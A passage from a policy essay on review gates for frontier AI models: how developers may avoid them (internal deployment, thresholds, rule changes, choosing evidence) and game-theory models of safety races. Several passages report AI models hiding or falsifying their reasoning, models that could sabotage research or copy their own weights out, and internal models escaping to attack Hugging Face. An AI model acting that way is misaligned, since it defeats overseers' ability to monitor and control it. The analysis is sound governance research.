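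Foreign competition is a harder problem. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If a 60-day wait sets a lab back four months, as Gould and Bostock estimate, a lead of six to twelve months shrinks to two to eight, assuming Chinese developers don't slow down too. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would protect the lead with tighter controls on exports to China.

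Lifland draws a different conclusion from the same lead, which is far shorter than the slowdown he wants. A domestic gate therefore probably wouldn't be enough without an agreement with China. A gate could also help preserve the lead by checking security before training, which would make it harder for a foreign government to steal the weights of the best American model. If a government can steal them, the lead is gone whether or not anyone slows down.

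The most important objection for designing a gate is the lack of agreed criteria. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports the power to block models but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Even under a good procedure that makes them give reasons, officials would still have to decide how much risk is too much.

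One response is to have outsiders set the thresholds. Newman and colleagues recommend that governments, academics and civil society help choose them, with a margin of safety for uncertainty. They cite a survey in which experts rated thresholds for intolerable risk among the best ways to reduce systemic risks from AI. Some of the experts said the thresholds might work only if legitimate third parties chose them. Involving outsiders would deal with the conflict of interest, but they face the same scientific uncertainty as the companies.

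Another response is to regulate something easier to measure. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than wait for proof that each model is safe. Amodei had suggested such a cap in September but now prefers capability thresholds, because they reward companies for making models safer. A cap is easier for an inspector to check, but it slows careful and careless developers alike. Amodei's approach is better only if reviewers can recognise adequate safeguards. The evidence from Astra suggests that they sometimes can for a specific danger such as hacking, but much less reliably for a model that may be hiding its abilities.

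### How far the comparison with field experiments holds

The SPICE testbed cost about £160,000, while a frontier training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A thorough review would therefore take a much smaller share of an AI project's budget. But delay costs an AI developer far more, so it has much more reason to fight a postponement than the SPICE engineers did.

The case for gates in AI is stronger because some mistakes can't be reversed. The SPICE test would have left behind only water, whereas stolen or published model weights can spread too widely to be recalled. Research on dangerous pathogens is a closer comparison, since a virus can also multiply after it escapes.

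The comparison is weaker because AI has several competing developers. When the SPICE team gave up its balloon flight, no competitor was ready to fly one a few months later. Parekh reports that the leading American AI labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so stopping one of them may change who builds a dangerous model without preventing it from being built. A gate for AI has to cover all the leading developers, or at least make it unprofitable for any one of them to go ahead when the others stop.

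Profit makes voluntary restraint less likely. SPICE had no product to sell, and Watson could withdraw the trial without answering to shareholders. Even so, a single patent application made people doubt the project's motives. Commercial interests are normal in frontier AI, so a rule requiring their disclosure to reviewers would be useful but would rarely reveal anything unexpected.

The SPICE review was also slower than AI developers would tolerate. About a year and a half passed between the meeting to plan the gate and the end of the trial, whereas OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first public warning. A panel would need its members, criteria and access to the company in place before such a warning, because agreeing on what to ask could take all 27 days.

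## How a developer could avoid a gate, and what would make that harder

A gate can stop only the models that reach it. A developer that expects a refusal or a long delay has a reason to avoid review, and it can often do so without breaking a rule. The table lists eight ways to do this, each with a parallel from climate or pathogen research.

| Route | Earlier parallel | Seen in AI? |
|---|---|---|
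| Arguing that the model falls outside the definition | NIH never referred the EcoHealth grant to the P3CO panel | Yes, though the cases are disputed |
| Staying under a numerical threshold, or splitting the work | Governments exempted small studies when they agreed to discourage geoengineering | Only feared |
| Calling a release a preview or an update | The SCoPEx team treated its Swedish flight as a hardware check | One reported preview; updates only feared |
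| Keeping the model for internal deployment | Stardust develops its particle with private money and little publicity | Heavy internal use, yes; a wish to avoid review, not shown |
| Moving the activity or its funding | Make Sunsets released its balloons in Mexico | Only feared |
| Rewriting the rule | The White House dropped new pathogen rules the day before they took effect | Yes |
| Choosing the reviewers or the evidence | The health department reviewed research that it wanted to fund | Yes |
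| Pressing on until reviewers give way | The SPICE team announced its test a week after the panel's chair advised postponing it | Alleged |

Several of these people weren't trying to evade anything. NIH had a defensible reason for not referring the EcoHealth grant, and the SPICE team had its funder's encouragement. An AI developer will usually have an innocent explanation too, and it will often be true, so countermeasures work best when they don't require anyone to prove a motive.

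### Definitions, thresholds and labels

A developer that decides whether a rule covers its own model will tend to choose the reading that saves it work. OpenAI relied on its own reading of its framework when it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. State laws also leave room for interpretation. California's SB 53 and New York's nearly identical RAISE Act require a developer to review its safeguards before it uses a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that neither law defines "extensively".

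In the LessWrong post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests penalising a developer that says its model isn't covered and later finds that it is. The 2026 policy on pathogen research has a similar penalty for false declarations and adds random audits. Companies would respond by submitting many harmless models, so reviewers would need more staff or a quick way to clear easy cases. The penalty should also be lighter for a company that reports its own mistake, because otherwise companies would have little reason to look for mistakes.

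A numerical threshold, such as the EU's for training compute, leaves less to argue about but is easier to plan around. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) warns that a developer could use a large model it never sells to help train a smaller one that stays under the threshold. Developers also train small models this way to make cheaper products, so regulators can't treat it as a sign of evasion. Regulators could count the larger model's training compute toward the smaller model's total. But that would subject many harmless small models to the rules, and it would work only if officials checked developers' reports and examined models that never reach the market.

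A developer could avoid a gate by calling a release a "preview" or an "update", even if the label is accurate. Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 with the public in India before the Deployment Safety Board had cleared the model, though the test was small compared with a full launch. Updates are harder to check because SB 53 lets each company decide when it has changed a model enough to require new disclosures. *Internal Deployment Gaps* describes a hypothetical system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day through February. By March the system could be far more capable, even though no single change looked important.

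A reviewer can deal with this by comparing each version with the last one that passed review, rather than with the version just before it. annawang's proposal works this way. The comparison requires frequent testing and an agreed measure of capability, and such a measure is hard to provide while new models keep exceeding what existing tests can measure.

### Models that stay inside the company

A release gate does not apply to a model that its developer never releases. Anthropic described such a model, Model 2, in August 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, and staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release it and said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to sell.

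That explanation is plausible, and the company disclosed the model in a public report, so this was hardly concealment. But the model did a lot of work without ever going through a release decision. Anthropic also admitted it was less confident in this assessment than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the article, the models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and the most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it. Staff and outside researchers were debating whether to keep future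 frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility starts in training and that it may hold back even at a cost. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputes that it has much stronger models than the public does.

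The article's sources are unnamed, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so it can't show what share of staff agree. It is good evidence that the debate is happening, but weaker evidence that nobody can control the models.

Anthropic's spokesperson was right about internal use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) explains that internal models often have access to the company's training systems, safety tests, security controls and model weights. Employees may use versions without the usual safety filters. A misaligned model could sabotage research, interfere with the training of its successor or copy its own weights out of the company, and a malicious employee could do similar damage with the model's help.

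Outsiders are also less likely to notice. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an attack, and OpenAI disclosed days later that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). Hugging Face could raise the alarm because it was the victim, but no outsider could have done so if the models had only corrupted the training data for OpenAI's next model.

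Even when a company does release a model, a release gate does not cover the time the company has it internally beforehand. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before launching it.

The law partly covers internal use. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to submit summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, but not the test data behind them. *Internal Deployment Gaps* found no way for regulators to verify the summaries independently. A federal bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would forbid developers to deploy a model that didn't comply with its requirements, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so the ban wouldn't apply to a model used only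 internally.

In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that the EU's AI Act exempts unreleased models. The act applies to systems a company puts into service for its own use, which could include a model that helps staff with commercial research. However, developers have to give regulators their most detailed reports only when a model goes on the market.

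### Why a strict release gate can keep models inside

A developer can profit from a model by selling access to it and by using it to speed up its own work. A release gate makes selling access harder but does not affect the developer's internal use of the model.

Suppose selling a model would earn a developer $500 million in profit, and a review would cost it $100 million in delay and preparation. The developer goes through the review, but if stricter rules raise the cost to $600 million, it does better to keep the model for its own staff. Customers then can't misuse the model, but outside researchers can't test it either, and the developer still uses it to write code and help build its successor.

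In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects this incentive to grow even without a new gate. Releasing a model requires filters, product design and legal work, which take effort away from research. A powerful release might also provoke the public or the government. Current sales matter less to a company that expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first.

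Some researchers expect companies to keep models capable of AI research internal. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question, half expected this and only 20% expected public release. This is a small sample of opinion, and interviewees also mentioned pressures against keeping models internal, including the need for revenue, leaks and a culture of boasting. One pointed out that a company can sell a smaller model trained from the strong one. That may be the most likely outcome, since it brings in money and keeps the best model away from competitors.

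There is little evidence that a gate has caused a developer to withhold a model. Anthropic restricted Mythos in April, two months before the US government set up its voluntary review.

### Closing the internal route

The most direct answer is a gate before internal use. Under annawang's proposal, a developer would file a fingerprint of a model's exact weights with an auditor, then wait a fixed number of days before using that version for anything except safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Training could continue during the wait, because a developer that had to stop training for each test would submit fewer versions. In an emergency, the auditor could end the wait early for one version to deal with a specific incident.

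The fingerprint would let the auditor confirm that staff were using the version the developer had filed. It wouldn't reveal a version that nobody had filed, so the auditor would also need to see which models were running on the company's computers. The developer's research would slow down. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait for every new model would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks.

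Anthropic's own 14-day wait leaves more to the company's discretion. Häggström (2026) quotes the commitment in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and considers the wait hopelessly short. During it, staff may not apply any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". It isn't obvious whether that includes routine coding or generating training data, and staff used Model 2 for both.

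Patel would instead bar developers from using a model to build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days. Brinton makes a similar proposal in *If it's not safe for the public*. A developer would then gain much less by keeping a model internal, because a model refused at the release gate could not be used for AI research either.

Patel argues that a model too untrustworthy for the public is certainly too untrustworthy to build the next one. This is convincing if the worry is that the model will act on its own, but less so if the worry is misuse, since a company could sensibly let vetted employees use a model that might help a stranger make a weapon. A rule against using a model that was refused release to build the next one would also put reviewers under heavy pressure to approve releases, because a refusal would delay the company's research as well as its sales.

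Reporting is the least demanding measure. Delaney and colleagues want a developer to write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, setting out the model's means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) likewise calls for specific disclosures to regulators and the public. But the company writes the report itself, and the report doesn't stop it from using the model. Employees may be the only people who can say that a report is false, so whistleblower protection is important. SB 53 provides some, but the RAISE Act doesn't.

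### Moving away or changing the rule

No frontier developer appears to have relocated to escape burdensome regulation, though *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) notes in passing that companies might. A company with thousands of staff and several data centres can choose where it uses a particular model more easily than it can move. The EU's rules on internal use apply to systems that a company puts into service in the EU, so a model that only employees in California use may escape them.

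A government can respond by making review a condition of selling anything in its market, wherever the company does its research. Some companies would then withdraw from smaller markets, and inspectors would need to work in other countries. Switching to private funding, which fell outside the P3CO framework, hardly matters in AI because private money already pays for most frontier models.

Rewriting the rule is one of the best-documented ways to avoid a gate. OpenAI and Anthropic have both revised their frameworks close to a launch. Companies also help to write laws. In October 2026 someone leaked a draft federal safety bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, said the draft put its published proposals into legislative language and didn't contain everything it wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not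 Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected to the terms and to the company offering them as a template. Lobbying is legal and legislators need technical help, but the first draft of a bill often determines what everyone else argues about.

A simple safeguard for company frameworks is to apply looser rules only to models whose training starts after the change, while stricter rules could apply at once. But a badly written rule would then stay in force for months, and people would disagree about which changes were stricter. Congress could require companies to publish the draft laws they circulate, though this would make some companies less willing to help.

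### Choosing the evidence and pressing on

In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged a weakness in Anthropic's long safety reports, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) singled out this sentence because she grades companies on how complete their documents are.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example. Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version, in which the company gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was accurate, and Anthropic believed its estimate was more likely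 too high than too low, but a reader would probably have concluded that the speed-up was well below two.

The public knows about this because METR had seen both versions. Reviewers should therefore choose what they examine, and a public body should choose the reviewers. The company could still redact the published report, but not the copy that goes to the public body. More people would know the company's trade secrets, and it would be hard to find enough qualified reviewers without ties to the industry.

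A developer can also release a model before it is settled whether the requirements were met. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the group thinks this may have broken SB 53. OpenAI published a system card and a safety overview, so the dispute is presumably over what those documents left out. If the group is right, California can seek a fine, but the models are already in use.

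The pressure continues after a release. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic was trying to relax some safeguards on Mythos and Fable because customers had complained about refusals. Fewer needless refusals would improve the product, but a panel's approval of a model with the old safeguards doesn't cover the same model with weaker ones.

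To make it less rewarding for a developer to keep applying, the answer should remain "no" until reviewers change it, a new application should require new evidence, and an approval should lapse when the safeguards change substantially. These rules would make mistaken refusals last longer and could delay small repairs while they wait for review.

Strict liability would make a developer pay for harm even if it had taken reasonable care. It would apply however the developer had avoided review. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that it might not work, could curtail open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. A company that is liable for what its customers do may prefer to do the work itself, which would give it another reason to keep its best models for internal use.

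### When a competing developer complies

A developer that submits to review may lose business to one that doesn't. When Anthropic refused terms for the military use of Claude, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Defense Department within hours of the government's response, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns.

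*To regulate or not* (2019) turns this kind of competition into a simple game. It assumes the following:

- Two firms race over many rounds towards a large prize, such as dominance of the AI market.
- Each firm either always takes safety precautions or never does. Precautions cost money and time, so a firm that skips them moves *s* times as fast.
- The faster firm wins. Firms that move at the same speed share the prize equally on average.
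- A firm that skips precautions has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its gains.
- Over time, firms tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

If the prize is large enough, the smaller earnings along the way and the direct cost of precautions hardly matter. The model counts gains per round, so a prize won twice as fast is worth twice as much. With the prize set at 1, a firm can expect these payoffs:

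| | Rival takes precautions | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| Firm takes precautions | 1/2 | 0 |
| Firm skips them | (1 − p)s | (1 − p)s/2 |

A firm that considers its rival equally likely to do either will compare the totals of the two rows. It takes precautions if 1/2 is greater than 3(1 − p)s/2, which means that

p > 1 − 1/(3s).

Two firms do better if both take precautions than if both skip them once the risk of disaster, p, exceeds 1 − 1/s, where s is a firm's speed without precautions divided by its speed with them. This threshold is much lower than the risk at which either firm has enough reason to take precautions on its own. If skipping precautions makes a firm 50% faster, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%.

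*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) finds that only the range between these two points needs regulation, and that punishing every unsafe firm regardless of the conditions can suppress useful innovation. The second finding depends on the questionable assumption that a disaster wipes out the firm's gains but harms nobody else. If the public also suffers, regulation is justified at a much lower risk than 33%.

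The 2019 model also includes the chance that someone catches the unsafe firm. In a simplified version, suppose the risk of disaster is 50%, the unsafe firm is again 50% faster, and a firm that gets caught loses everything while its rival gains nothing as a result. A firm then does better by taking precautions only if the chance of getting caught is above about 56%. Regulators might catch unsafe firms that often for public releases. For internal deployment, where regulators see only what the company reports, the chance is probably much lower.

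*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) adds an option for both firms to promise to be safe and face punishment if they break the promise. This could avoid some of the harm from blanket rules, but the firms would still need a way to detect violations. A gate that companies can easily avoid may also be more harmful than it appears. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) gives a similar warning using a different model, in which one company builds a general technology, another adapts it, and a regulator sets a minimum investment in safety.

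### What avoidance does to a gate's value

In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 models are unacceptable, and the gate stops 80% of the unacceptable models and 10% of the acceptable ones. Suppose half of the unacceptable models never reach the gate.

| | Every model reviewed | Half the unacceptable models avoid review |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable models stopped | 40 | 20 |
| Unacceptable models in use | 10 | 30 |
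| Acceptable models wrongly stopped | 95 | 95 |
| Share of stops that are correct | 30% | 17% |
| Unacceptable share of models that pass | 1.2% | 0.6% |

The number of unacceptable models in use triples, but officials who judged the gate by its own records would conclude that it was improving, because a smaller share of the models it passes are unacceptable. Developers who submitted their models would have more reason to complain, since 83% of the stops are now mistakes.

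The benefit per model falls from 0.04H to 0.02H, where H is the average harm avoided by stopping an unacceptable model. The costs barely change, so the gate pays only if

0.02H > 0.095D + C.

If a wrongful stop (D) costs $100 million and a review (C) costs $5 million, the average harm now has to exceed $725 million, about twice as much as before. That threshold could be higher, because developers with the most dangerous models may have the most to gain from avoiding review. If the missing half accounts for 80% of the potential harm, the benefit falls to 0.008H and the average harm has to exceed about $1.8 billion.

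A stricter gate can therefore stop fewer unacceptable models than a lenient one. If developers avoid a lenient gate for 5 of the 50 unacceptable models, and it catches 60% of the other 45, it stops 27, compared with 20 for the strict gate.

Closing the routes around the gate may be a better investment than improving the tests. If the average harm is $1 billion, bringing the missing models through the strict gate is worth $20 million for each of the 1,000 models, or four times the assumed cost of a review. That would justify paying for many auditors inside AI companies, if they could find the models that nobody had submitted.
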